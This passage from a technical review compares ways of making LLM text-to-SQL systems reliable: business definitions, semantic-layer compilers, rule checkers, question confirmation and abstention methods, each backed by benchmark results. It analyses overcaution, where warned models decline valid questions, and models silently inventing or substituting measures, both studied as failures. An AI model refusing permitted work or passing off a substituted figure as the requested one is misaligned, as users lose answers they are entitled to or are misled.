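Later work allows an actual count for a similar design. Pillai (2026), in *GROUND*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 100 questions about invented car-dealership records, of which 82 had an answer in the data. One version of the system had only the schema, and another also had exact definitions of measures and categories. The published rates give these counts:

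| Prompt | Right result | Ran but wrong | Error or no query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema only | 0 | 78 | 4 |
| Schema with definitions | 41 | 40 | 1 |

The definitions halved the number of silent failures, yet 40 of the 41 remaining failures were silent. The schema-only version scored zero because most measures depend on filters that no schema contains, such as leaving out warranty repairs. With the definitions, the model never left out a required filter and never counted a repair once per line. But its prompt contained no rules about which dealers each user may see, and on 35 of the 100 questions the query did not apply them. The prompt also lacked the approved joins and date conventions, so this is a harsh test of written definitions, but it does show that their benefit does not extend beyond what they cover.

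Pillai repeated the comparison with 40 questions about real complaints to the US road-safety agency. With or without the definitions, 97 percent of the queries ran. The definitions raised accuracy only from 65 to 68 percent, so silent failures fell from about 32 to 29 percent. The definitions again eliminated missing filters, but a third of the queries in both versions broke a rule about whose complaints the user may see. The definitions alone also did not make the model any better at declining, since both versions responded correctly to 16 of the 18 dealership questions that called for a refusal or a clarifying question.

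### Larger and smaller gains elsewhere

The largest published gain comes from a drug-safety study by Painter and colleagues, which used 60 questions from user logs for a database with more than 500 tables. GPT-4 answered 5 correctly (8.3 percent) when given only the schema and 47 (78.3 percent) when also given a document of business rules. Rumiantsau and Fokeev attribute the study to Bayer, but it was done at GlaxoSmithKline.

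The model is old now, and the comparison overstates how much the document helps. The schema was a 290-page file, too long for the prompt, so software split it into 1,000-character pieces and gave GPT-4 the seven that best matched each question. GPT-4 may often not have seen the tables it needed. In a third run, the researchers cut the schema down to the 33 tables used in their own gold queries, and GPT-4 still got only 6 questions right, so removing irrelevant tables can't explain most of the improvement. The document also covers 33 tables, which suggests that its writers knew what the test required. The study's "fail" grade combines refusals, broken queries and wrong results, so readers can't count the silent failures.

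BIRD's hints are much shorter than these documents, but they raised GPT-4's accuracy from 34.88 to 54.89 percent, according to figures Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite.

*EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result from 1,066 questions based on one company's real records and user logs. The best system, a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 6.8 percent correctly with the schema, 15.9 percent with a business document, and 21.4 percent with short extracts that experts had picked for each question. The documents average roughly 3,500 to 5,500 tokens in most subject areas, about twice as long as Contoso's, so length probably isn't the main problem. The queries are long, and many combine several business rules.

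On a sample of 212 questions, experts with the same extracts as the agent got 84 percent right, while the agent got 20 percent. The extracts evidently contained most of what the queries needed, but the agent couldn't turn it into SQL. The researchers also classified 982 failures from another model, Qwen 3.6 Max. Most were faults that don't usually stop a query from running: 55 percent were wrong filters, 14 percent covered the wrong period, department or other scope, and 10 percent totalled the data incorrectly.

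### Whether good tables make the document unnecessary

Jacob Matson, who works at the database company MotherDuck, argues that most organisations should tidy their tables instead of writing definitions into the prompt. MotherDuck's *Does "AI-Ready Data" simply mean "Good Data Modeling"?* reports that current models reached about 95 percent accuracy on BIRD Mini-Dev without definitions. The benchmark's databases average seven tables, with clear names and simple joins. Adding a comment to every column raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.1 points. The comments helped most on a confusing database of payment cards, where accuracy rose 8.7 points, and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on a clear one about schools.

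The 95 percent figure depends on a lenient judge, another language model that accepted any answer it predicted a person would accept. Strict comparison with the gold queries gave 58 to 64 percent, which is certainly too low, since Matson found wrong gold queries for 49 of the 151 questions checked by hand. But the answers that failed the strict comparison and were accepted by the judge included 57 with missing rows, 33 with extra rows and 14 that were empty. Many may be reasonable readings of a vague question, but some look exactly like silent failures, and judging whether an answer is acceptable is a poor way to tell them apart. Matson also assumes that a person or a model will check the output before anybody uses it, and the experiments on how often people notice errors give little reason to rely on that.

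Contoso is a useful test of the argument because its tables have clear names, such as `FactOnlineSales`, and the models still failed on half the questions. Better data modelling could have prevented some of those failures. A view (a saved query that behaves like a table) named `current_stock` could return only the latest count for each product, and a true-or-false column could replace "WorkDay" and "WeekEnd". For the shop, a view that excludes cancelled orders would make the revenue filter unnecessary. These repairs are better than a written warning because the model can't skip them as long as it queries the view. But a table name can't specify what staff mean by "sales" or how the company calculates its return rate.

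Mergers make names even less reliable. Replying to Matson in *The 7-Table Fallacy*, Timothy Cook, whose company Axius SDC sells a competing approach, gives the example of a firm that has bought several others. In one of the firm's systems, `revenue` includes returned goods, while in another it excludes them and follows a financial year that starts in April.

Matson changed position in June 2026, in MotherDuck's *The Surprising Truth About AI-Native Semantic Layers*, after trying DABstep, a benchmark with simple payment tables and complicated fee rules. The score was 93 percent when Matson put the rules into the prompt and built them into views and other database objects. It was 100 percent on 445 questions when Matson left the tables alone and gave the model an indexed set of written rules to consult. The perfect score is weak evidence of accuracy on new questions, because Matson revised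 the rules against the same 445 until no errors remained. The wording also suited one cheap model, Gemini 3 Flash, which sometimes wrote SQL without consulting the index, so Matson had to move the most important rules into the part of the prompt that the model always receives.

### Stale and wrong definitions

A wrong definition can do more damage than a missing one, because the model applies it every time. Suppose the shop installs new order software that records cancelled orders as "void". The document's definition still excludes only orders with the status "cancelled". The query still runs, but revenue now includes every order cancelled since the change. If 4 percent of sales by value end in cancellation, revenue for each new month is overstated by about 4 percent.

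Without a definition, the model might include cancelled orders in some answers but not others, and two colleagues who compared figures would notice the disagreement. With the outdated definition, their figures match. Repeating the question or asking other models gives the same wrong total. An explanation of the query also looks reassuring, because it correctly describes the query as leaving out cancelled orders. Even a test set can miss the error if its gold queries use the old filter, or if it runs on a copy of the database from before the change.

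The accuracy of Anthropic's system on internal tests fell from about 95 to about 65 percent in a month as the tables changed and the documents fell out of date. The company now keeps the documents in the same code repository as the table definitions, and an automatic check flags any change to a reporting table that doesn't include an edit to the documents. About 90 percent of changes to reporting tables now include one. The company also compares each department's main figures with an approved dashboard every day, which can expose a stale definition if the dashboard gets its numbers another way.

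The documents are worth this upkeep to Anthropic, where Claude answered at most 21 percent of test questions correctly without written instructions and over 95 percent with them. The instructions also cover how to carry out an analysis, so the definitions account for only part of the improvement. When the company asked a model to write definitions from raw tables and old queries, the definitions looked plausible but repeated the ambiguities they were meant to remove, and accuracy was lower than with a smaller set written by people. Anthropic still lets Claude draft documentation, but makes a named person responsible for what each measure means.

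## Enforcing business definitions with a compiler or rule checks

Omni's agent read a warning about a join that inflates results and used the join anyway. One remedy is a compiler, a program that translates requests into SQL by fixed rules, so the model never writes a query. Another is a rule checker, which lets the model write queries but rejects any query that breaks a business definition.

### How a request becomes SQL

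Rumiantsau and Fokeev list Cube, dbt's Semantic Layer, Snowflake's Semantic Views and AtScale as compiled semantic layers. For the shop, with a date column added to `orders`, the definitions might look like this (each product has its own format):

```
MEASURES
revenue       SUM(orders.total) where orders.status <> 'cancelled'
lines_sold    COUNT(order_lines.line_id)

DIMENSIONS
product       order_lines.product
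order_month   month of orders.order_date

LINKS
order_lines.order_id = orders.order_id    many lines to one order
```

Dimensions are the properties by which users filter or group a measure. Suppose the manager asks, "How much did orders with a shelf or a mirror bring in?"

1. The model receives the question with the names and descriptions of the measures and dimensions. It doesn't need to see the tables.
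2. The model returns a short request for the measure `revenue`, limited to the products `Shelf` and `Mirror`.
3. The compiler looks up each name in the request. A request for `profit` would stop here with an error, because the file contains no such measure.
4. The compiler writes the SQL. The file declares that an order can have many lines, so the compiler selects the orders first and adds up their totals afterwards. It also adds the filter for cancelled orders.
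5. The database runs the query and returns $100.

```sql
SELECT SUM(total) FROM orders
WHERE status <> 'cancelled'
  AND order_id IN (SELECT order_id FROM order_lines
                   WHERE product IN ('Shelf', 'Mirror'));
```

The business name and the physical column stay separate. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) gives a sample definition in which the measure `orderedRevenue` has a description for the model and a column expression for the compiler.

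Requests for two measures at once need more care. If the manager wants revenue and the number of lines sold, and neither order is cancelled, a single joined query counts the 4 lines correctly but returns $350 in revenue instead of $150. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) describes a compiler that avoids this error by computing each measure separately and then joining the totals. If it has no safe way to combine the measures, it refuses.

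Ai's compiler also prevents an error that the shop's tables are too simple to show. In the insurance database it works on, one table links people to policies, and a code in each row gives the person's role, such as policy holder or selling agent. A query that doesn't filter by this code mixes the roles. Ai defines "holds" and "sold" as separate links, each with its own code. The model picks a link from a list, and the compiler adds the matching code to the query.

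### Errors that a compiler removes and leaves

| Error | What happens with a compiler |
|---|---|
| An order counts once per line | Removed, if the file declares the link correctly |
| Wrong formula, or a required filter missing | Removed for every measure in the file |
| The model makes up a column or measure | Error message |
| The model picks `revenue` when the manager meant units sold | Silent failure |
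| The request covers the wrong month | Silent failure |
| The filter says `lamp` and the table says `Lamp` | Silent failure, unless the system looks up the stored values |
| The definition is wrong or out of date | Silent failure in every answer that uses it |

The error message for undefined measures gives only partial protection. If the manager asks for profit, the model may request `profit` and get an error. But it may instead request `revenue`, the closest measure available, and report the result as profit. The compiler can't detect this substitution because the request is valid and the compiler has no access to the manager's question.

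### The dbt Labs benchmark

dbt Labs makes dbt, a widely used tool for building tables in data warehouses, and sells a semantic layer whose compiler is called MetricFlow. In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, dbt Labs employees Ganz and Perigaud (2026) compared that layer with models writing their own SQL. They ran each of 11 questions about claims, policies and premiums 20 times. The questions came from the ACME Insurance benchmark, which the software company data.world created.

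One question is about the total loss on each claim. The layer defines total loss as loss payments plus loss reserves, a definition shown in the documentation of SLayer, another semantic layer. A model that writes SQL had to work that out from the tables. It had the full schema in its prompt, which Ganz and Perigaud note would be impractical for a larger database.

On the original tables, the published percentages give these counts of right answers:

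| Method | 8 questions the layer covers (160 runs) | 3 it cannot express (60 runs) | All (220 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic layer, either model | 160 | 0 | 160 (72.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing SQL | 100 | 42 | 142 (64.5%) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex writing SQL | 82 | 60 | 142 (64.5%) |

The three uncovered questions need longer chains of joins than MetricFlow supports. dbt Labs' *Comparing models and thinking effort* says they test "whether models correctly refuse or fail gracefully", but the tables contain the answers, so a refusal is an explicit failure. GPT-5.3 Codex answered them correctly in all 60 runs. dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)* (2026) cautions that such results show only whether the model "happened to produce correct SQL". A perfect record over 60 runs is unlikely to be luck, although three questions are too few to predict the model's performance on others.

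Ganz and Perigaud recommend using the layer where accuracy matters and falling back on SQL for exploratory questions that the layer doesn't cover. On this benchmark, the fallback would have given GPT-5.3 Codex a perfect score. Sonnet would have gained 42 right answers and at most 18 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if one wrong answer does less harm than about 2.3 right answers do good. A fallback would probably do worse on a company's own data, since the same models wrote correct SQL in only 51 to 63 percent of runs on the other eight questions. The interface also needs to mark fallback answers, or users will trust them as much as the compiled ones.

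Ganz and Perigaud then asked a language model to write as few extra dbt models as it could to bring all 11 questions within the layer's reach. (A dbt model is a table or view built from other tables.) It wrote three, which join some of the tables in advance. They reran both methods with the new tables:

| Model | Semantic layer | Writing SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.2% (216 of 220) | 90.0% (198) |
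| GPT-5.3 Codex | 100% (220) | 84.1% (185) |

The new tables raised the SQL writers' scores by 26 and 20 points, which supports Matson's argument for tidier tables. The compiler still added another 8 to 16 points. These results are close to a best case for the layer, because the extra tables were designed around the test questions and dbt Labs has a commercial interest in the result.

### Whether the layer ever returns wrong data silently

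Ganz and Perigaud write that the semantic layer "never silently returns wrong data." Sonnet's four failed runs may contradict this. The article doesn't explain how they failed, and the text of dbt Labs' *Repeated runs on selected models*, which accompanies the run data, doesn't separate error messages from wrong numbers.

A model can fail even on a question that the layer covers. In a smaller comparison in the article, Claude Opus 4.6 answered the eight covered questions five times at each of four levels of reasoning effort and scored 87.2 or 87.5 percent every time. Failing one question of the eight in all five runs would give exactly 87.5 percent, so Opus probably failed the same question repeatedly. It may have consistently chosen the wrong measure or dimension, or its request may have always ended in an error. In the 2023 version of the test, GPT-4 scored 83.1 percent on the same eight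 questions, with MetricFlow writing the SQL.

The claim can't hold as a guarantee, because the article says the query is correct "if it picks the right metric and dimensions". If the model picks wrong ones that the layer also defines, MetricFlow compiles them and the database returns a number. 11 questions are too few to establish how often this happens. If the 20 runs of each question count as one observation, GPT-5.3 Codex's perfect score is compatible with a failure rate as high as 24 percent on new questions.

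Ai's study provides the separate counts that dbt Labs' article lacks. It uses 38 questions from the same insurance benchmark, with three runs each on GPT-5.6 Luna:

| System | Right | Refused | Wrong | Right only by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes SQL from the schema | 78 | 0 | 29 | 7 |
| Model selects, compiler writes SQL | 113 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o judged the cases that comparing results directly couldn't settle, including the seven where it thought a faulty query matched the reference only on this data. The compiled system's refusals reduced coverage only slightly. It first refused in 10 of the 114 runs, but retried each in a new conversation that included the reason for the refusal, and nine of the retries succeeded.

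The comparison favours the compiled system in several ways. The other system had no business definitions and no means of refusing. Ai improved the compiler while looking at the test questions, and left out six of the benchmark's 44 questions after seeing the systems' output. Two of the six had reference queries that can count amounts more than once, three ran into differences between SQLite and the original database, and one was disputed. With all 44 included, the compiled system answered 38 questions correctly in all three runs, and the other system answered 22. Even if the 38 questions left after the exclusions had been new to the compiler, zero silent failures on them would still be consistent with a true silent failure rate of almost 8 percent.

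Ai also had to change the data to expose some errors. In one example, a plain join and a safe query both returned 2 on the benchmark's database. After Ai added a row that should make no difference to the answer, the plain join returned 3 and the safe query still returned 2. A company can test its own definitions the same way, by adding a line to an order and checking that revenue doesn't change.

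Muller-Molina (2026), in *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark*, reports a perfect score on dbt Labs' 11 questions without the three extra tables. Muller-Molina's company, Bodo, makes PyDough, a query language in which joins come from a prepared map of the database. A program builds the map from the schema and statistics about the data, and a language model adds column descriptions. A reference to an undefined property is a compile error. The compiler doesn't account for the whole score, because the system also wrote three candidate queries for each question and used the result they agreed on, or had a model judge between them when they disagreed. The model still writes its own filters and sums, so PyDough prevents bad joins more reliably than wrong formulas.

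### Checking the SQL that a model writes

A rule checker allows more varied questions than a compiler, because the model can write any query that passes. Pillai's full system, GROUND, works this way. The model receives the definitions, the approved joins, the conventions for dates, and a rule about which rows the user may see. After it writes a query, a program checks several things:

- The tables and columns exist, and the joins are on the approved list.
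- The query contains the approved formula for the measure.
- Counts are at the right level, so that a repair with three lines counts once.
- The required filters are present, such as the one that leaves out warranty repairs.
- The user's access rule is present and no wider than it should be.
- A question about a period has a date filter.

If a check fails, the model gets a list of the faults and can revise the query or decline, up to three times.

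On the 82 dealership questions with an answer in the data, GROUND returned 78 correct results and 4 that differed from the answer key. With written definitions alone, 41 were correct and 40 differed. One of GROUND's four mismatches had the right numbers in a different layout. The other three questions didn't mention a year, and GROUND used the current year to date while the answer key assumed 2025. Pillai treats these as faults in the questions and has since added the year, but users also leave out the year. A user who meant 2025 would have received a wrong number from a query that passed every check.

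The largest difference is in how often access rules were broken. When a manager for the western region asks for last month's service revenue, the query should cover only western dealers. Without the rule, it returns a national total, which is wrong and also discloses other regions' data. Pillai writes that the version with written definitions broke these rules on 35 to 47 percent of questions, though the result tables show about a third in both datasets. GROUND did not break them in any run on the four models Pillai tested.

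Pillai concludes that access rules have to be enforced, but the experiment can't show this, because the version with written definitions never received the rules. GROUND had them in its prompt, and its first query passed every check in 73 of 82 cases. The other 9 queries needed revision. Most of the improvement may therefore come from telling the model the rules. Enforcement still matters for private data, where one leak can be serious. Testing a version with the rules in its prompt but no checks would show how much each part contributes.

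The finding of zero violations also calls for some caution because the same code checks GROUND's queries and scores them, so a violation it can't recognise would pass both times. The accuracy figures are more independent because Pillai wrote the gold queries for the 40 road-safety questions by hand. In the main test, GROUND matched the gold query on every question that called for one.

Pillai then wrote 40 harder questions about the road-safety data and ran them on all four models. Sixteen of them ask for plausible measures that nobody had defined, such as an "injury rate". For the questions that did call for a query, the published rates give these shares:

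| Model | Right, no definitions or checks | Right, GROUND | Ran but wrong, no definitions or checks | Ran but wrong, GROUND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50% | 86% | 45% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71% | 91% | 24% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 60% | 26% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32% | 25% | 63% | 38% |

For the two Claude models, GROUND turned many wrong answers into right ones. GPT-5.2 and Llama gained no right answers, but they had far fewer silent failures because more of their attempts ended without a working query. Judged by accuracy alone, GROUND did not help GPT-5.2 and hurt Llama, but both score higher with it when each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1.

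Even with governance, Llama returned a wrong result on 38 percent of these questions, so "safe" is too generous in Pillai's claim that governance makes a weak model "safe, not smart". Llama's queries had the right filters and respected the access rules, but the numbers were wrong for other reasons.

Undefined measures were harder to catch. When asked for the year-over-year change in complaints, Opus made up a growth formula in all three runs instead of declining. GROUND's prompt lists some undefined measures that the model should refuse to calculate, but this one wasn't on the list, and the checks didn't stop the query. Opus responded correctly to 86 percent of the questions that called for a refusal or a clarifying question, and Llama to 71 percent. A compiler that accepts only defined measures would have blocked the made-up formula, though the model could still have substituted a defined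 measure for the one requested.

GROUND used about five times as many tokens per question as a model given only the schema, and took 1.3 times as long. Nearly all of the extra tokens came from its long prompt. Providers can store a prompt that stays the same between questions and charge less for reusing it, so the difference in cost could be smaller than the difference in tokens.

### When the rules are wrong

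Rule checks for generated queries predate GROUND and the current models. *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering* (Allemang and Sequeda, 2024) tested them on the insurance benchmark at data.world, which sells a product that includes them. The system converts the database into a knowledge graph, a network of things and the relations between them, and GPT-4 queries it in the SPARQL language. An ontology states which kinds of things each relation can connect. For example, "sold by agent" leads from a policy to an agent. If a query treats the agent as the thing sold, a rule detects the reversal and a program writes an explanation in English. GPT-4 then rewrites the query, and after three failed attempts the system returns "unknown".

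With the checks, 72.6 percent of answers were right, 8 percent were "unknown" and 19.4 percent were wrong. In the group's earlier test without them, 54.2 percent were right and 45.8 percent were wrong. The system now does more good than harm as long as each wrong answer cancels the benefit of fewer than about 3.7 right ones. Without the checks, the limit was about 1.2. But about seven in ten of the remaining failures were wrong answers that the checks missed. In the repair step, GPT-4 received the faulty query and the list of faults but not the user's question, so it could produce a query that satisfies the ontology but answers a different question.

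The checker probably also rejected some correct queries. GPT-4 was right 54.2 percent of the time without checks, but only 42.9 percent of its first attempts were both right and accepted by the checker. The two figures come from separate runs, so chance may explain part of the gap.

Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, examined this problem directly. They illustrate it with three questions about Dublin:

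| Question | Query | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| When was Dublin founded? | Looks up Dublin's birth date | Caught, because only people have birth dates |
| What is the population of Dublin? | Looks up the population, correctly | False alarm, because the ontology doesn't list "population" |
| Who founded Dublin? | Finds people born in Dublin | Missed, because people can be born in cities |

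The main test used UniProt, a public protein database, with agents built on seven models. The ontology that UniProt's experts publish wrongly flagged more correct answers than one a program derived from the data. On the agents' real answers, its flags were only marginally more precise than flags placed at random. A false alarm can do more damage than a needless refusal, because an agent that has to try again may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

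This result doesn't carry over directly to a company's measure definitions. UniProt's ontology describes proteins for scientists and wasn't meant for checking queries, whereas a rule that revenue excludes cancelled orders is meant to be applied to them. The result still means that a builder should run the checks on queries known to be right before trusting them. Pillai did this, and the checks flagged none of the gold queries for the 100 dealership questions. But a program had generated most of those queries from the same definitions that the checks use, so they were almost bound to pass. Queries that the company's analysts wrote before the checks existed would be a harder test.

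### Confirming the question before computing the answer

Neither a compiler nor a rule checker can tell that the manager meant units sold when the model requested revenue. Wu proposes to have the user check this. In the design described in *Never the Number*, a language model may influence which question the system answers, but never the value it returns. The system handles a question in five steps:

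1. The model or other software picks out what the user has specified, such as a product, a city and a date.
2. Fixed code looks for a matching question template. Each template comes with a table, a formula and the columns to use.
3. If details are missing, the system asks for them. If no template fits, it offers the nearest questions that it can answer.
4. The system restates the complete question in ordinary language, and the user confirms it.
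5. Fixed code turns the confirmed question into SQL, and the database computes the value.

For the shop, the restatement might read, "Revenue from orders that include a shelf or a mirror, without cancelled orders, for June 2026. Is that right?" A manager who wanted units sold, or revenue for May, can object before any number appears. The same template produces both the restatement and the SQL, so the restatement describes what the query will compute if the template is correct.

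Wu calls this kind of refusal "structural abstention". The system declines because it has no template for the question, whereas in "statistical abstention" it produces an answer and then estimates whether to trust it. Structural abstention is more predictable, but it covers only questions somebody has prepared for. It also depends on the first step preserving what the user meant. If the software turns "profit" into "revenue", a template will still fit, and only the confirmation can expose the change.

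Wu's main example concerns stores that can belong to two classes at once, premium-tier and standard authorised. If a user asks for phone sales in both classes in one city, adding the two class totals counts some stores twice, and the user would have no way to tell. Wu's system detects the overlap and asks the user to take one class at a time. Wu's claim that the request has no correct answer goes too far, because most managers would want each store counted once, and the system could ask them to confirm that interpretation. It asks them to choose a class instead because it has no template for the combined total, so the problem is partly the system's limited coverage.

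Wu acknowledges that the design can still fail silently in two ways. A user may agree to the restatement without reading it properly, and a mistake in a template produces a wrong number every time the template is used. In the experiments on checking answers, people overlooked many errors, but they were checking completed answers and queries. A one-sentence question may be easier to judge. Wu knows of no study comparing how often users notice errors with this design and with SQL written by a model, and describes the central claim as untested.

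The approach suits users who can't inspect the query, ask the same kinds of question repeatedly, and lose more from a wrong answer than from a refusal. It would get in the way of an analyst who reads SQL and explores new questions. The confirmation also adds a turn for every user, including those whose first question was clear.

Wu led the development of such a system at Apple. It had a few thousand templates, and sales staff used it for about two years. Wu publishes no figures for its accuracy, speed or use, and the team never measured what share of questions the system answered directly, asked about or declined, so nobody can say how much the refusals limited its usefulness. By the end of the period Wu describes, the team was replacing the templates with an agent that looks up names and dates and then writes its own SQL. The agent can answer more questions, but Wu lists its failure mode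 as a "fluent wrong answer".

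## Deciding whether to answer, ask or refuse before writing SQL

An agent that writes its own SQL can attempt almost any question, including ones it should not answer. A builder can add a step that decides, before the agent writes any SQL, whether to answer the question, ask the user about it or refuse.

### Why ambiguous and unanswerable questions need different replies

*ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which systems talk to simulated users, defines ambiguous and unanswerable questions by how many different queries correctly answer them, given the database and any written definitions. Two queries count as different if some possible state of the data would make them return different results. A question is ambiguous if it has two or more such queries and unanswerable if it has none.

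The shop manager's question about the average order has at least two correct queries, and one reply from the manager is enough to settle which to run. The question about profit has no correct query, and no reply from the manager would change that.

Whether a question is ambiguous or unanswerable can depend on who knows the missing fact. Sullutrone and colleagues class "List the students in my department" as ambiguous, because there is one valid query per department and the user knows which department is theirs. They class a request for letter grades as unanswerable if nobody has recorded which marks earn an A. The second case is less clear-cut, because the user may know the grading scale. A refusal that names the missing scale lets such a user supply it and still tells other users why their question can't be answered.

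In their tests, eight open models usually detected a problem with a question but often misidentified it. A system that makes this mistake can't reliably choose between asking and refusing. Research on the distinction predates these models. *Know What I Don't Know* (Wang et al., 2023) sorted ambiguous and unanswerable questions into finer categories.

### Telling the model to refuse

The simplest method is an instruction in the prompt. *PremiseSQL* tests it on 1,800 questions from Spider and BIRD and on a flawed version of each, made by changing the question or its schema to introduce one flaw. Sixteen models answered both sets under three prompts. The first only asked for SQL, the second added that the question might contain errors, and the third stated that the question was flawed, which was untrue for the originals.

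| Prompt | Flaws noticed | SQL withheld on flawed questions | SQL written for originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 32% | 18% | 99% |
| "May contain errors" | 67% | 64% | 90% |
| "Is flawed" | 93% | 94% | 52% |

(The third column gives half credit for a partial refusal.)

Models vary widely around these averages. With the mild warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro withheld SQL on 71 percent of the flawed questions and still wrote it for nearly all the originals. DeepSeek V3.2 withheld it on 91 percent but wrote it for only 46 percent of the originals. Under the plain prompt, which gave no warning, newer models didn't consistently find more flaws than older ones. Claude Opus 5.5 found 49 percent, compared with 28 percent for Opus 4.6, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found only 25 percent, compared with 42 percent for the older V3.2.

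Whether the warning is worth adding depends on how many questions are flawed. If 10 percent are, then at the average rates the mild warning would stop about 46 more false answers per 1,000 questions and lose about 77 answers to valid questions. If all of those lost answers would have been right, the mild warning is worth adding when one wrong answer outweighs more than about 1.7 right ones. Replacing it with the strong warning would stop another 30 false answers but lose another 342 answers to valid questions, which is worthwhile only when one wrong answer outweighs more than about 11 right ones.

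With the mild warning, models detected over 90 percent of contradictions and 86 percent of questions that need outside knowledge, but only 24 percent of ambiguous questions and 19 percent of those with unclear intent. An instruction to look for errors can therefore increase correct refusals even though models still miss most ambiguous questions. In 73 percent of the failures the researchers analysed, the model filled the gap with its own assumption.

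Prompts can use examples as an alternative to stern wording. *Query Carefully* (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B written rules for when not to answer, along with sample questions for a biomedical database. Including unanswerable questions among the samples did not reduce the model's accuracy on answerable ones.

### Training a detector on the model's activations

A model's activations may contain evidence that a question is unanswerable even when the model writes SQL for it. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the prompt and that later layers use to produce the output. In *LatentRefusal*, Ren, Hu and colleagues (2026) train a small separate network, called a probe, to predict from these activations whether the question is answerable.

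1. The language model reads the question and the schema, and stops before it writes anything.
2. The probe receives the activations from one layer near the middle of the model.
3. It outputs a probability that the question is answerable.
4. If the probability is below a chosen threshold, the system refuses. Otherwise the model writes the SQL.

The language model doesn't change. The probe has 19 million parameters, less than 0.3 percent of the model's size, and includes a gate that gives less weight to irrelevant parts of the schema. The gate helps because a schema can fill most of the prompt, while the evidence of a problem may be one missing column. On one dataset, a much simpler linear probe scored about 17 points lower.

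Ren and colleagues tested the probe on two open models with 8 billion parameters each. They used an internal set of Chinese business questions, AMBROSIA (ambiguous database questions), TriageSQL (answerable and unanswerable database questions) and SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension, with no database). Each test set had 300 examples. The score is F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged items that deserve the flag, with recall, the share of deserving items that get it. These are the results for Qwen-3-8B, with a prompted DeepSeek model for comparison:

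| Method | Business | AMBROSIA | TriageSQL | SQuAD 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentRefusal | 98.8 | 80.9 | 87.1 | 88.6 | 88.8 |
| SAPLMA, an earlier probe | 97.8 | 81.2 | 82.6 | 76.8 | 84.6 |
| DeepSeek, told to judge answerability | 97.2 | 70.3 | 77.8 | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| Disagreement among ten sampled outputs | 72.7 | 58.0 | 66.6 | 82.4 | 70.0 |
| Model rates its own answer | 68.1 | 60.2 | 56.3 | 87.4 | 68.0 |

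Most of the lead over SAPLMA comes from SQuAD, which doesn't involve SQL. On the three database sets, the average is 88.9, compared with 87.2 for SAPLMA, and chance could explain that gap with so few examples. On the other model, Llama-3.1-8B, the lead on those sets is nearly four points.

The probe adds about 2 milliseconds to the 52 that the model needs to read the prompt, whereas sampling ten outputs takes at least ten times as long. Training the probe takes about 300 labelled questions and ten minutes on one data-centre GPU, but it must be retrained for each new subject area. It also needs access to the model's activations, which companies that sell access to models through an API generally don't provide.

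An F1 score doesn't show which kind of mistake the probe makes. For TriageSQL, Ren and colleagues report 77.2 percent precision, 99.8 percent recall and 85 percent accuracy, without saying whether "positive" means answerable or unanswerable. These figures imply that the probe classified almost all of one class correctly but got about 30 percent of the other wrong, so it either let through about 30 percent of the unanswerable questions or refused about 30 percent of the answerable ones. Letting through unanswerable questions would be a serious weakness in a hospital, while refusing answerable ones would be a serious weakness in a sales department, so a builder has to measure both rates before using such a probe.

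Ren and colleagues also count ambiguous questions as unanswerable, so their probe would refuse the question about the average order. It sometimes fails to flag a question when the database has only a near match, such as a revenue column when the user wants gross profit. Using that column can produce a believable wrong number.

### Deciding by rule

In Pillai's GROUND, the model chooses whether to decline. Lee's QueryProof leaves that choice to a program, which consults the semantic layer and the catalogue of tables, columns and stored values:

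1. If the request would change data or is otherwise forbidden, the program refuses before any model sees it.
2. If the requested period lies outside the data, a filter value doesn't exist, or no measure or column matches the request, the program abstains.
3. If a phrase matches two defined measures, or only a concept that the layer leaves undefined, the program asks the user.
4. Otherwise a model with 7 billion parameters writes the SQL.

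For example, "gross revenue" matches one measure, so the program goes ahead, but "revenue" matches two, so it asks the user for clarification. The model also helps to match phrases to measures, but the program checks its suggestions. Lee tried letting the model choose between two matching measures. This avoided a few needless requests for clarification but produced four times as many false answers to ambiguous questions, so Lee switched the option off.

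The program also checks the query before it runs, looking for unknown or retired columns, forbidden joins and commands that change data. Afterwards it checks that the query applied the required filters and the right period, and that the result is neither empty nor impossible. These checks rejected none of 140 queries known to be right. However, 14 of the 86 answers that passed on the development questions were wrong, as were 8 of the 24 that passed on a separate validation set.

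**The benchmark.** Lee's WarehouseReliabilityBench has 400 questions about two invented companies, an online shop and a software business. Only 184 have a correct SQL answer. Like TrustSQL it includes unanswerable questions, and it adds ambiguous questions, forbidden requests and questions whose obvious column has been renamed or retired. Lee kept 80 questions for a final test and ran each system on them once. The main comparison was with a model of 32 billion parameters that received a direct prompt:

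| Outcome on 80 questions | QueryProof | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 24 | 16 |
| Correct clarification, abstention or refusal | 19 | 8 |
| Wrong number for an answerable question | 0 | 4 |
| Query for an answerable question crashed | 0 | 16 |
| Answered an ambiguous question | 4 | 16 |
| Answered an unanswerable question | 9 | 13 |
| Gave no answer, but not the reply required | 8 | 3 |
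| Declined or queried a clear question | 16 | 4 |

QueryProof gave 37 answers, of which 13 were false, a false success rate of 35 percent. The larger model's rate was 75 percent (49 of 65) with its 16 crashed queries counted as answers. Those crashes are explicit failures under the definitions used here, and without them its rate is 67 percent (33 of 49).

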